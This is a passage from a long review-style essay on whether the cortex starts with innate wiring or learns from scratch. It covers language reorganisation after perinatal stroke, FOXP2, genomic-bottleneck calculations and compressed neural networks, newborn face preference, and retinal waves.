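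"Normal" can also include scores well below average. *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen's encephalitis* describes what appear to be the same six children as having recovered a normal verbal IQ, which it defines as above 70, a threshold two standard deviations below average. It also cites a study of 40 patients in which people who lost the hemisphere that was not dominant for language had better language afterwards than those who lost the dominant one. The hemispheres are therefore not fully interchangeable by the time of a typical operation.

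The evidence that younger children recover more language after epilepsy surgery is poor. *Surgical Treatment of Pediatric Epileptic Encephalopathies* discusses a review of 43 children in which the cause of the epilepsy predicted language better than age did. Age at surgery did not predict recovery after left-sided operations. After right-sided operations for acquired disease, older children did better. Children who need surgery very early may have more extensive brain disease, which would hide any benefit of being younger.

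Adults who have strokes rarely recover as completely as people who had them at birth, so flexibility probably declines at some point. Newport and colleagues suggest this is because young children process language on both sides of the brain and gradually stop using the right. The results from toddlers and four-year-olds make this explanation less likely, unless the change happens very early. Ozernov-Palchik and colleagues suggest instead that the right-hemisphere areas may become more specialised for other things, such as tone of voice and social perception.

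### General-purpose cortex or a matching region?

These recoveries don't necessarily show that any healthy cortex can learn language. If it could, language should often settle in undamaged tissue near the stroke. Some of the people Newport and colleagues studied had damage to only the front or only the back of the usual language territory, which seemed to leave enough healthy cortex for part of the network to stay on the left. But the frontal and temporal parts usually developed together on the right.

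*Functional partitioning of sentence processing and emotional prosody* reports that right-hemisphere language areas after an early stroke have a spatial arrangement similar to the normal one on the left. The right hemisphere normally processes emotion in the voice, and Newport and colleagues found that their participants processed both language and vocal emotion there, in largely separate areas. The occipital responses to language in people born blind suggest that other cortex can contribute to language processing, but nobody has shown that it can replace the whole network.

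The other explanation is that the right hemisphere has a matching region that is innately just as suited to language. In *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing*, Martin, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022) compared 39 children with 14 young adults and found that a faint version of the language pattern persists on the right in healthy adults. Early damage may therefore strengthen an ability the right side already has, much as Makin and Krakauer would expect.

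This explains the location better, but the matching region need not have a special circuit, because areas in mirror-image positions also have roughly mirror-image connections. Some of these connections form early. According to *Functional reorganization of brain regions supporting artificial grammar learning*, newborns already have an adult-like pathway from the front of the temporal lobe to the frontal lobe, though the link between the temporal lobe and Broca's area matures later. *Right Structural and Functional Reorganization in Four-Year-Old Children* found that, after a left-sided stroke at birth, children had better language if one of these pathways was more developed on the right. This is only a correlation, and using language may have strengthened the pathway.

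The visual word form area can move too. Seydell-Greenwald, Vladyko and colleagues, in *Right-Lateralization of the Visual Word Form Area after Left-Hemisphere Perinatal Stroke*, found it on the right in people whose language was on the right, although its usual site on the left was intact and responded normally to pictures of places. It most likely moved because of its connections to language areas, and connections could determine where language itself develops in the same way. The stroke cases are therefore strong evidence against the idea that any part of the cortex can support language, but they fit a shared learning rule just as well as a circuit for grammar.

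### Learning real and impossible grammar

*Broca's Area and the Language Instinct* (2003), by Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to find a biological preference for human grammar. In two fMRI experiments, each with about a dozen participants, German speakers learned some real rules of Italian or Japanese. They also learned invented rules that used the same vocabulary but are impossible in human languages, such as putting the negative a fixed number of words into the sentence.

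Activity in Broca's area increased as participants learned the real rules but not as they learned the invented ones. The result was similar for Italian and Japanese, so it did not depend on the language resembling German. Musso and colleagues concluded that biological constraints and experience interact in Broca's area.

The experiment shows that adult brains treat the two kinds of rule differently, but not that the difference is innate. Decades of using a human language could have trained the participants' Broca's area to handle phrases better than counted positions. The invented rules may also have encouraged a different strategy, such as counting. The study was small, and it predates the method now used to separate the language region of Broca's area from the general-purpose region next to it in each person.

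Petersson, Forkstam and Ingvar (2004), in *Artificial syntactic violations activate Broca’s region*, found that Broca's area also responded when sequences broke the rules of an artificial grammar. This suggests a more general role in processing structured sequences, though it does not rule out a preference for the structures found in human languages. A better test of innateness would compare how infants' brains respond to rules that are possible and impossible in human languages, before the infants have learned much grammar.

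### What FOXP2 does and does not show

People often cite the gene FOXP2 as evidence that evolution prepared the brain for language. In 2001 Cecilia Lai, Simon Fisher and colleagues found that a change to a single letter of this gene causes a severe speech disorder in a British family known as KE. The disorder affects about half the family, over three generations. Those affected struggle to make the rapid, precise mouth movements that speech requires, and they tend to do poorly on tests of grammar.

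Changes to the gene FOXP2 can disrupt both speech and language, but it is not a gene for grammar. It makes a protein that switches other genes on or off, and many other animals have a version of it. The gene is active in the lungs and in several parts of the brain, including the cortex, basal ganglia and cerebellum. In 2007 Sebastian Haesler and colleagues reduced its activity in part of the basal ganglia of young zebra finches, and the birds then copied their tutors' songs inaccurately.

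This suggests that FOXP2 helps animals learn complicated sequences of movement. The KE family's difficulty with grammar could result from their difficulty with speech, or the gene could affect the two separately. Either way, FOXP2 does not specify a grammatical rule or mark out a cortical area for language. If a circuit for grammar did evolve, many genes with other functions probably help build it, so a mutation that impaired only grammar might be very hard to find.

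## How much cortical wiring can the genome specify?

An animal inherits its wiring only through its genes and the egg cell, and the human genome holds far less information than a list of the cortex's connections would need. This limit, called the genomic bottleneck, still leaves plenty of room for detailed wiring rules, including different ones for each cortical area. It therefore doesn't prove that the cortex must start out empty.

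### A list of every synapse

DNA is a chain of four kinds of base, so each position can hold two bits, or the answers to two yes-or-no questions. *The complete sequence of a human genome* reports a length of 3.055 billion base pairs without the Y chromosome. Rounding up to 3.1 billion gives

3.1 billion × 2 = 6.2 billion bits

or a little under 800 megabytes.

The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, and about 150 trillion synapses, according to *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003). The simplest wiring list would take each neuron in turn and name the target of every synapse it makes. Picking one target out of 16 billion takes log₂(16 billion), or about 34 bits, so the list needs

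150 trillion × 34 ≈ 5.1 quadrillion bits

This is roughly 800,000 times what the genome can hold, and the list does not even include the strengths of the synapses.

The inputs are uncertain, but with better ones the genome would still be far too small to list every synapse. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) found an average of 164 trillion synapses, but in only five brains. Three studies of cortical neurons gave averages between 10 and 21 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that even the average for the whole brain could lie anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. However, doubling the number of neurons adds only one bit per synapse. Assuming that every neuron connects only to cells among its nearest 100,000 would save more. Naming a target would then take 17 bits, but the genome would still be about 400,000 times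 too small.

The gap widens if only part of the genome matters. Natural selection removes harmful mutations, so important stretches of DNA change more slowly than the rest. Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, compared 240 species and estimated that selection has conserved at least 332 million bases of the human genome, or 10.7 per cent. These bases can hold 664 million bits, and the list of synapses is 7.7 million times longer. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, estimated a lower share of 8.2 per cent, which makes the list about 10 million times too long.

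Conservation across species is an imperfect guide to which DNA matters. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, notes that about half of the DNA under selection in placental mammals may function only in particular lineages, which makes it harder to detect by comparing many species. On the other hand, the conserved DNA has to specify the whole body, including the liver and immune system, and not only the cortex.

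### Wiring rules that would fit

Suppose instead that the genome specifies only how likely different kinds of cell are to connect. Take the 180 areas of the 2016 brain map and the 24 broad classes of cell that Jorstad and colleagues found in human cortex. A table could give, for every pair of areas and every pair of cell types, the chance that a cell of one type in one area connects to a cell of the other type in the other area. At 4 bits, each entry can take one of 16 values, and the whole table needs

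180 × 180 × 24 × 24 × 4 ≈ 75 million bits

This is about 1 per cent of the genome, or 11 per cent of the part that Christmas and colleagues found to be conserved. The table is only an illustration, and no stretch of DNA contains anything like it. Real rules would also have to account for distance, but giving every area its own probabilities for ten different distances would add only about 4 million bits.

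The genome is therefore too small to list every synapse but large enough to hold detailed wiring rules for each area. Its size also doesn't force the areas to share a circuit. A single table of local connections among 24 cell types takes about 2,300 bits, and separate tables for 180 areas take about 415,000 bits in total, less than a thousandth of what the conserved DNA can hold. A shortage of DNA is thus not a strong reason for evolution to reuse one circuit, though it may have had other reasons, such as the chance to improve every area at once.

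If the genome specified only the connection probabilities between cell types, two neighbouring cells of the same type would have the same chances of connecting to any other cell, so these probabilities alone could not tune one to faces and the other to hands. But rules this coarse can still produce useful behaviour. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who used simulated evolution to adjust the connection probabilities between cell types in networks of spiking neurons. The resulting networks could perform basic computations and control movement without first learning to.

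### Zador's case for innate wiring

The name "genomic bottleneck" comes from *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019). Zador starts from the observation that many animals are competent too soon after birth to have learned much, and he does not use the limit to argue that the brain starts out empty. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by a foster mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents. The chicks that responded to number when they left the dark are a similar case.

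Zador also explains why evolution would favour such abilities. Suppose one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth, while a rival starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. If the two are otherwise equal, the first will outcompete the rival, because more of its young survive and they can breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay when it eventually leads to better performance, as it can when surroundings change within a lifetime. An animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, for instance, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

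If these abilities are innate, the genome must specify the wiring behind them. The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify every connection individually. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A grid showing which neurons connect to which would take 302², or about 91,000, bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. For the whole human brain, Zador assumes 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses at 37 bits each, for a total of 3.7 quadrillion bits. This is about 600,000 times the capacity of the human genome, so he concludes that the genome must encode rules for wiring instead of a wiring diagram.

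He suggests that the limit may even be an advantage, because rules compact enough to fit in the genome are likely to work in many situations. His evidence is that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so evolution could apparently have relaxed the limit. This argument is weak because selection seems to have conserved only about a tenth of human DNA, so a genome's length reveals little about how much functional information it contains.

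Zador's position is closer to cortical uniformity than his criticism of learning might suggest. He cites the similar wiring of visual and auditory cortex as a likely example of a general rule, and thinks a canonical circuit might support a wide variety of tasks with minor variations. He rejects the idea that an animal starts as a blank slate. His evidence against it is strong for behaviour but less informative about the neocortex, because it includes evidence from spiders, which have no neocortex. One of his cortical examples is the face area, which he thinks may provide an innate scaffold for learning particular faces. Results from the monkeys raised without seeing faces make that example doubtful.

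### Passing a network through a bottleneck

Zador and three colleagues later tested how much ability a small artificial "genome" can hold. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a small network to generate the weights of a large one. For a large network that recognises handwritten digits, the method works like this:

1. Every neuron in the large network gets a label of ten binary digits, which play the part of molecules on a cell's surface.
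2. The small network takes the labels of any two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every connected pair produces the whole large network.
3. The large network trains briefly on 10,000 pictures of digits, which changes its weights.
4. The small network trains to reproduce the new weights as closely as it can. It then generates a fresh large network, and the cycle repeats, 500 times in all.

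The aim is to make the following quantity small:

J = E₀ + γH

where E₀ is the error of a freshly generated large network before it trains, H is the complexity of the small network, and γ sets how much complexity counts. In practice, the researchers chose a size for the small network and then reduced the error as far as they could.

The table compares freshly generated networks with ordinary ones that started from random weights and were fully trained. Guessing scores 10 per cent on both tasks.

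| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Correct before training | Ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in 10 categories | About 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, performance on the digits fell to chance, so the small network had captured the arrangement of the weights and not just their typical sizes. The method also worked for the video game BeamRider, where a network compressed about 3,500-fold played almost as well at the start of training as an ordinary network did after training.

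These results weaken the argument that a small genome implies a cortex with no innate content. Most of what a network needs to recognize digits fitted into 1,973 numbers, so a small genome does not by itself rule out innate content.

On the photographs, the generated networks started at a higher level than ordinary networks but then improved along the same curve. A network generated to read digits was slower than a random one at learning to recognise clothes. Compression did sometimes help with a new task, though. When the photograph network's first layer was reused in a network learning house numbers, the compressed version reached 50 per cent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, while a direct copy needed 4.8. Compression had apparently kept the features that both tasks share. A compressed network that controlled a simulated running cheetah also adapted much faster than a direct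 copy when gravity was made 50 per cent stronger. The uncompressed network had learned odd tricks, such as gliding along on its back, which it first had to unlearn. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the method to modular networks whose activity loops back on itself. On two different tasks, the generated networks did as well as directly trained ones, and their weights were far more compressible.

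Even if the list of cortical synapses were compressed 3,500-fold, it would still take up about 1.5 trillion bits, more than 200 times the capacity of the genome. Networks larger than these might compress further, because the number of digits needed to label each neuron grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. But giving each neuron a unique label does not guarantee that a small network can generate good weights.

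The method also changes the "genome" to match what the large network has just learned, whereas an animal's learning does not rewrite its DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that natural selection could have a similar overall effect. Their experiment shows that compact rules can specify skilled networks, but it does not show that evolution would find such rules.

### Blueprint, program or recipe

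The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger objects to treating the genome as a store of information about the finished brain, as counting bits does. In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, he argues that the genome contains no description of the final product and that its information must unfold through growth, which takes time and energy. At each step, active genes make products that change which genes become active next. He calls this "a continuous feedback process between the genome and its products" (quoted in TechTalks, *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain*, 2021).

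A short program can produce an intricate structure. Suppose each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and each cell in the next row is determined by the three nearest cells above it. If the left one is 0, the new cell is 1 when at least one of the other two is 1. If the left one is 1, the new cell is 1 only when the other two are both 0. Starting from a single 1 surrounded by zeros, the next rows are 111, 11001 and 1101111, and the pattern soon looks irregular. The rule takes only 8 bits to write down, one for each combination of three cells, yet the first thousand rows of the pattern contain a million cells.

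But a short program cannot produce every pattern. Eight bits can specify only 256 rules, so they can produce at most 256 patterns from the same starting row. Similarly, development can turn a small genome into an elaborate cortex, but it could not produce most conceivable wiring diagrams. The objection therefore corrects the usual reading of the bottleneck, but the limit remains. A small genome could in principle produce precise wiring if that wiring follows from a compact rule. The worm's genome also has room for a complete list of connections but need not contain one.

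Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, reject the blueprint metaphor for similar reasons: each part of a blueprint matches a part of the product, and a blueprint doesn't explain how to build anything. They are also wary of the word "program", which suggests separate instructions carried out in a fixed order. A recipe is a closer comparison, because a cook only sets up the right conditions and chemistry does the rest.

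Mitchell and Cheney compare evolution and development to the two halves of a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network. The first half compresses examples, such as pictures of horses, into a small set of numbers, and the second can expand similar numbers into new pictures of horses that differ in detail. They propose that evolution does the compressing and development does the expanding. Just as no single number has to represent a horse's leg, no stretch of DNA has to represent a connection between neurons. Unlike the artificial network, a growing embryo has to build the machinery that expands the code.

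This challenges Zador less than his word "blueprints" suggests, because he means rules for wiring, and Mitchell and Cheney agree with him that the genome is too small to specify every cell. Their account matters more for the table of connection probabilities. If each gene influences many connections at once, evolution might be unable to adjust one cortical area without disturbing others, even though the genome has room for separate rules. Mitchell and Cheney think evolution has favoured codes in which traits can change independently, but they present this as part of a new model that still needs testing.

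### What identical genes leave open

If genes fixed every connection, animals with the same genes would have the same wiring. *The Interscutularis Muscle Connectome* tested this for the nerve fibres that control a small muscle in the mouse. Each neuron's fibre branched differently. Matching neurons on the left and right of one mouse differed as much as neurons from different mice, although the two sides had the same genes and presumably the same surroundings. The wiring of *C. elegans*, by contrast, hardly varies.

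*Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* compared wiring maps from two fruit flies and found that more than half of the connections between particular neurons were not reproducible. Most of these were weak. The strong, highly reliable connections made up 7 to 16 per cent of the total but contained 50 to 70 per cent of the synapses. Development therefore seems to reproduce the fly's strong connections reliably and leave many weak ones to chance or experience.

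Comparisons like these set an upper limit on what genes specify. If a connection differs between genetically identical animals, their genes did not fix it, although they may have fixed its probability. A connection that all of the animals share could still result from similar experiences. Nobody can yet set such a limit for the cortex with much confidence, because the muscle study concerns nerves outside the brain and the detailed MICrONS map of visual cortex comes from a single mouse. Even large differences in wiring would not rule out an innate skill, since circuits with different connections can behave alike, as the simulations of the crustacean stomach circuit showed.

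### Looking for the rules

Barabási and Barabási (2020), in *A Genetic Model of the Connectome*, reasoned that if genetic rules make neurons with one genetic identity tend to connect to neurons with another, the wiring should contain blocks in which every cell in one group connects to every cell in a second. A single rule linking 100 cells to 200 others would account for 20,000 connections. The researchers found many such blocks in three species, and the neurons within them often had similar patterns of gene activity.

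Koike, Nakae and colleagues (2026) looked for wiring rules across the whole mouse brain in *A data-driven framework linking the connectome to spatial gene expression gradients*. They started from the theory that growing fibres find their targets by matching chemical labels, such as the ephrins mentioned earlier. They combined the activity of 763 genes with a map of connections between 213 brain regions (Neuroscience News, *Decoding the Brain’s Genetic Wiring Map*). According to Nagoya University (2026), the gradients of gene activity they identified could reconstruct the map with high accuracy and captured patterns that the distance between regions could not explain.

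This is useful evidence that gene activity and long-range wiring are related. However, PsyPost's *new computational tool decodes the molecular rules of brain connectivity* notes that the data came from adult mice. They therefore cannot show that the gradients guided the fibres during development. Wiring between regions is the easiest part for a genome to specify, because recording whether each of 213 regions sends fibres to each of the others takes only about 45,000 bits. The bottleneck matters for connections between individual cells, which the study did not examine.

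Two projects looked for compact descriptions of wiring at that finer scale. *Decoding Cortical Microcircuits* (2025) trained a model to generate wiring like that in the MICrONS map from a small set of numbers, and *Unveiling and Steering Connectome Organization with Interpretable Latent Variables* (2025) did much the same for the fruit fly. Both cite the small size of the genome as a reason to expect such a description to exist. But the models were trained on mature brains, and experience can also create regular patterns of wiring, so finding a compact description does not show that genes supplied it.

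A newer method could measure the connection probabilities directly. *Barcoded Rabies In Situ Connectomics for high-throughput reconstruction of neural circuits* describes a way to read out the connections and gene activity of individual neurons in the same tissue, and to separate the effect of cell type from that of distance. The genome has room to specify either one set of probabilities for all cortical areas or different sets for different areas. Applying the method to visual, motor and frontal cortex in very young animals could show whether one set fits all three before experience has had much effect.

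## Could innate knowledge come from outside the cortex, or from activity before birth?

The genome has room to specify innate skills, but those skills could lie outside the cortex. Newborn babies turn towards face-like patterns within an hour of birth, and the brainstem may drive these eye movements. If so, a baby could be born with useful knowledge even if none of it was in the cortex. The cortex may also start learning before birth, from activity that the nervous system generates by itself. These two ideas could explain much of what newborns can do, even if the cortex has no innate content, but both are hard to test.

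### Byrnes's division of the brain

In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes sorts most of the brain into two groups. His Learning Subsystem consists of the cerebellum, the striatum (a deep brain structure that helps select actions) and the whole cortex, in which he includes the hippocampus and part of the amygdala. The cortex and striatum make up about 80 per cent of the brain's volume and the cerebellum about 10 per cent. His Steering Subsystem consists of the hypothalamus, the brainstem and a few smaller structures, which work from birth. He thinks the thalamus does not fit neatly into either group, because it mainly serves the cortex's learning algorithm but also does other things.

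The Steering Subsystem can produce complex behaviour. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to a circuit for running away. Byrnes complains that Zador's critique of learning treats the brain as a single unit. A colt that walks within hours of birth is evidence that its brain contains innate knowledge, but that knowledge could be outside the cortex.

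He offers four lines of evidence that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch:

- Explanatory success: he has assumed the hypothesis for years while trying to explain facts about the brain and mind, and has not reached a dead end.
- Newborn behaviour: some researchers think that structures below the cortex control it.
- Uniformity: uniform tissue is unlikely to come with different skills built in.
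- Random wiring: some neurons seem to choose their inputs partly by chance, so the cells they connect to would have to learn what their signals mean.

Byrnes relies most on explanatory success, which is hard for other people to check because it depends on how satisfying they find his explanations. The argument from uniformity is incomplete because, as described at the start, two copies of one circuit can have different innate synaptic strengths. The arguments from newborn behaviour and random wiring are easier to test.

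### Random wiring and its critics

The argument from random wiring concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that are common in the cerebellum, part of the hippocampus and layer IV of many cortical areas. Each one mixes a few of the signals that reach it. Together they turn a small set of inputs into a much larger set of combinations, some of which will happen to be useful. Byrnes thinks each cell mixes a random selection of nearby inputs. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, far too many for the genome to specify the wiring of each one, and genetically identical flies differ in the wiring of similar cells.

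Suppose three nearby fibres signal "red", "round" and "moving", and each granule cell responds when two particular fibres are active. The same cell might respond to red, round things in one animal and to red, moving things in its twin. A gene that strengthened this cell's connection to a circuit for eating would help one twin find berries but not the other, so evolution could not build a food detector this way.

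A neuroscientist who commented on the post accepted this argument for the cerebellum and for flies, but not for the cortex. Neighbouring layer IV cells in sensory cortex usually respond to similar things, so a cell in layer II or III would receive much the same mixture of signals whichever of them it connected to. The connections from layer IV also follow a pattern, since synapses close together on a branch tend to be active together. Animals whose eyelids have been kept closed still have visual cells that respond most strongly to edges at particular angles.

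Byrnes asked whether this last finding would hold without retinal waves, the spontaneous activity that spreads across the retina before an animal can see. The neuroscientist replied that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as much as being born without eyes does. That supports Byrnes's suggestion that the cortex may be learning before it receives any images. It does not answer the objection about neighbouring cells, because genes could still give a patch of cortex a rough preference even if the finest details of its wiring were random.

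The neuroscientist also doubted that an animal has time to learn everything from scratch, and asked why evolution would not give the cortex a head start. Byrnes answered that the head start can come from the architecture, as it does in a convolutional network. The neuroscientist pointed out that an architecture or learning rule can put innate information into the weights very quickly. In the extreme case, a rule's first step could set every weight to its adult value. The network would technically start out empty, but hardly anyone would say it had learned those weights.

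### Newborns that follow faces

Some of the best evidence for innate knowledge outside the cortex concerns faces. In *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, Morton and Johnson (1991) describe an experiment with 24 babies who were 37 minutes old on average. An experimenter moved head-shaped cards slowly around each baby without knowing which pattern was on the front. The babies turned their eyes an average of 48 degrees to follow a simple drawing of a face, 40 degrees to follow one with scrambled features and 21 degrees to follow a blank card.

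In another experiment, 41 newborns followed a face further than three dark squares arranged like an upside-down face. The result for the same squares the right way up was unclear, because it did not differ significantly from either of the other two. Morton and Johnson nevertheless suggested that the innate template might be just three dark blobs where the eyes and mouth would be. The babies probably did not learn this preference in the minutes since birth, because it was no stronger in the older newborns than in the younger ones.

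Older infants behaved differently depending on the test:

| Age | Followed a face further than other patterns? | Looked longer at a still face? |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn | Yes | Mixed results |
| 5 weeks | Yes | No |
| 10 weeks | No | Yes |
| 19 weeks | No | No, they looked at it least |

A single, gradually improving skill could not easily produce this pattern, so Morton and Johnson proposed two mechanisms. CONSPEC contains a rough innate description of a face and makes the infant turn towards anything that matches it. CONLERN learns about faces from what the infant then sees. They placed CONSPEC below the cortex, probably in a pathway through the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that turns the eyes and head. This pathway matures before the one from the eye to the cortex. They suggested that the cortex takes over in the second or third month and suppresses the earlier response.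 By 19 weeks, infants know faces so well that a still drawing of one does not hold their interest.

Johnson, Senju and Tomalski recount that Gabriel Horn's work on imprinting in chicks inspired the theory. Damage to one forebrain region stops chicks from learning to recognise an object they have seen, but leaves their preference for hen-like objects intact. This is direct evidence that chicks have two separate mechanisms, whereas the evidence in humans comes from the timing of behaviour and brain development.

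The preference itself is probably innate. *Face detection mechanisms* cites evidence of it in human fetuses, and in newly hatched chicks and tortoises that had never seen a face. But newborns may prefer something more general than faces, such as any pattern with more detail in its upper half. A checkerboard designed to suit their eyesight attracted them far more than a face did. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* argues that newborns recognise individual faces with the same operations they use for any other object.

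The proposed location is less certain. According to *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, cells in the superior colliculus of monkeys respond about equally to upright and inverted face-like patterns. These cells could help detect faces, but they do not explain why human newborns prefer upright faces.

### Does the cortex control a newborn's movements?

Blumberg and Adolph (2023) argue in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition* that the cortex does not control any of an infant's movements until around three to six months after birth. On this view, newborns that look longer at a matching number of objects must be using structures below the cortex, unless researchers have misread the behaviour.

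Much of the evidence comes from stimulating the primary motor cortex with small electric currents. In rats, this first produces movement about 25 days after birth, although they can walk before then. In kittens, stimulation produces movement at only 5 per cent of sites before 60 days of age, but at about 67 per cent by 90 days. Before stimulation can produce movement, the motor cortex seems to work as a sensory area. In 20-day-old rats, for example, its cells fire after a limb moves instead of before. The superior colliculus matures much sooner, and stimulating it moves the eyes and limbs of two-day-old kittens. In humans, a cortical stroke around birth causes no immediate paralysis, and movement problems usually take at least six months to appear.

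Most studies of infant knowledge measure where babies look, and the evidence for eye movements is less direct. Connections from V1 to the next visual area do not seem to develop until after four months. The fibres linking the parietal cortex to frontal areas that control the eyes are not evident until three months or later.

In *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023) reply that the cortex may influence behaviour weakly at first and then more strongly over the first year. They point out that infants under six months already have organised activity in all the major cortical networks. Adults also use structures below the cortex when they think about number or categories, so a behaviour that depends on these structures can still involve thought.

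In their reply, *Infant action and cognition*, Blumberg and Adolph (2023) add macaques to the species in which the motor cortex begins to control movement late. But they acknowledge that they found no studies in any species that stimulated the cortex to test its control of the eyes. They also give conflicting accounts of what happens when magnetic pulses stimulate the motor cortex of human newborns. In their first article they report movement, but in their reply they report only electrical activity in the arm muscles. Either way, the cortex already has a working connection to the muscles, though newborns may not use it.

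Their case is strong for the limbs and plausible for the eyes, but it shows little about what the cortex contains. An innate face detector in the cortex would not affect a newborn's behaviour if the cortex could not yet move the eyes. Once its connections matured, the detector would become useful without any learning, which would contradict Byrnes. Late motor control therefore makes newborn behaviour poor evidence for innate knowledge in the cortex, but does not rule such knowledge out.

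### Cortical responses to faces in newborns

Recordings of brain activity suggest that the newborn cortex can already tell face-like patterns from others. In 2019, Marco Buiatti and colleagues used EEG to study babies one to four days old while they watched simple patterns fade in and out 0.8 times a second. Brain activity at that rate was stronger for upright face-like patterns than for inverted ones. The researchers traced the response to cortical regions that overlap with the ones adults use to process faces.

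This makes it unlikely that the cortex treats all patterns alike in the first days of life, but it does not show that the cortex causes babies to look at faces. The superior colliculus could detect the pattern and signal the cortex. The babies had also had at least a day to learn, which may be enough. *Neural Pathways of Visual Face Recognition Immediately After Birth* reports that 11 newborns, about five hours old on average, had different EEG responses to a new face than to one they had watched for one minute.

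### Monkeys with no experience of faces

In a 2008 study, Yoichi Sugita largely removed the opportunity to learn about faces by raising infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see any. When he showed them photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces to other objects and could tell individual faces of both species apart. After a month of seeing faces of only one species, they still distinguished those faces well but had great difficulty with faces of the other species.

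A template of three blobs could explain the preference but not the ability to tell individuals apart, because every face has the same three blobs. General visual learning might explain that ability, since the monkeys had spent months looking at other things. The AlexNet network described earlier also learned to tell faces apart without being trained on any.

The face preference of Sugita's monkeys seems to conflict with the behaviour of Arcaro and colleagues' face-deprived monkeys, which looked longer at hands than at faces. Hands may have become especially interesting to the latter monkeys, which may still have preferred faces to most other objects. Sugita's result also fits poorly with Morton and Johnson's timetable. His monkeys preferred faces at six months or older, whereas human infants no longer follow faces further than other patterns by about six weeks. The innate template may influence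 monkeys for longer, or their preference may have a different source.

### How a simple signal can teach a complex concept

An innate response to faces could help the cortex learn about them. Morton and Johnson suggested that CONSPEC might simply turn the infant's eyes towards faces, so that the cortex gets more visual input from them. It might also send a "learn now" signal whenever something matches its template. They could not tell which of these happens in infants.

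Even a crude template would help the cortex learn to recognise faces. Suppose that 10 of every 100 things an infant sees are faces, and that the template responds to 8 of the faces and 9 of the other things. If the cortex learned only when the template responded, faces would make up 8 of its 17 examples, or 47 per cent instead of 10 per cent. By learning what many of these examples have in common, the cortex could learn to recognise the faces that the template misses.

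In 2012, Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman showed that an innate signal can teach a concept without containing any description of it. They built a computer model that detects "mover" events, in which something moving touches a still object and the object then moves or changes. People readily notice such events. According to Torabian and Grossman's *When shapes are more than shapes* (2023), when one circle hits another and the second immediately moves off, adults see the first as the cause, but not if there is a delay before the second moves or a gap between the circles.

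The model watched ordinary videos of people, without labels, and learned in stages:

1. It detected mover events and stored an image of whatever caused the movement, which was often a hand.
2. From these examples it learned what hands look like, so it could recognise them when they were still.
3. It learned how hands relate to the rest of the body, which helped it to find hands in unusual positions.
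4. People usually look at an object as they take hold of it. The model therefore used the direction from a person's face to the point of contact as an example of where that person was looking.
5. It learned to estimate the direction of someone's gaze from the appearance of their head.

Hands are small and constantly change shape, so a learner that only looks for common patterns in images may overlook them. Ullman and colleagues found that mover events were a more effective teaching signal than the alternatives they tried. The model shows that an innate preference for one kind of event can lead to knowledge of hands and gaze, but not that infants learn this way or that the detector would be outside the cortex.

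In a brain, signals like these could form part of the separate cost functions that Marblestone and colleagues proposed for different cortical areas.

### Retinal waves

Long before an animal can see, cells in its retina fire in spontaneous bursts that spread to neighbouring cells. These retinal waves occur in the womb in monkeys, and in mice they continue until the eyes open about two weeks after birth. Nearby cells tend to fire together, so the waves carry information about how the retina is laid out.

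A simple Hebbian rule can use this information. Suppose that a cell in the visual pathway receives signals from two neighbouring retinal cells, a and b, and from a distant one, c. All three synapses start at the same strength. The cell's response is y = w_a x_a + w_b x_b + w_c x_c, and each synapse changes by

Δwᵢ = ηxᵢy

If one wave activates a and b together and the next activates only c, each pair of waves multiplies w_a and w_b by 1 + 2η and w_c by 1 + η. If η is 0.3, the synapses from a and b are each about 64 times as strong as the one from c after 20 pairs. If the cell also keeps its total synaptic strength constant, c loses nearly all its influence. The cell has then learned which inputs are neighbours without receiving any images.

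Experiments show that real visual systems need this activity. The neuroscientist who debated Byrnes cites mice that lack a receptor called beta-2. Their waves are less well coordinated than normal, their receptive fields are disrupted, and they fail to track moving stripes. But the receptor is also present elsewhere in the brain, so the altered waves may not cause every problem.

The brain could also learn about motion from these waves. In 2021, Xinxin Ge, Michael Crair and colleagues reported that shortly before a mouse's eyes open, the waves tend to move across its retina the way the scene will when the mouse runs forward. Disrupting this pattern altered how cells in the superior colliculus later responded to motion. So even structures below the cortex may learn some of their early abilities.

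### Selectivity before sight

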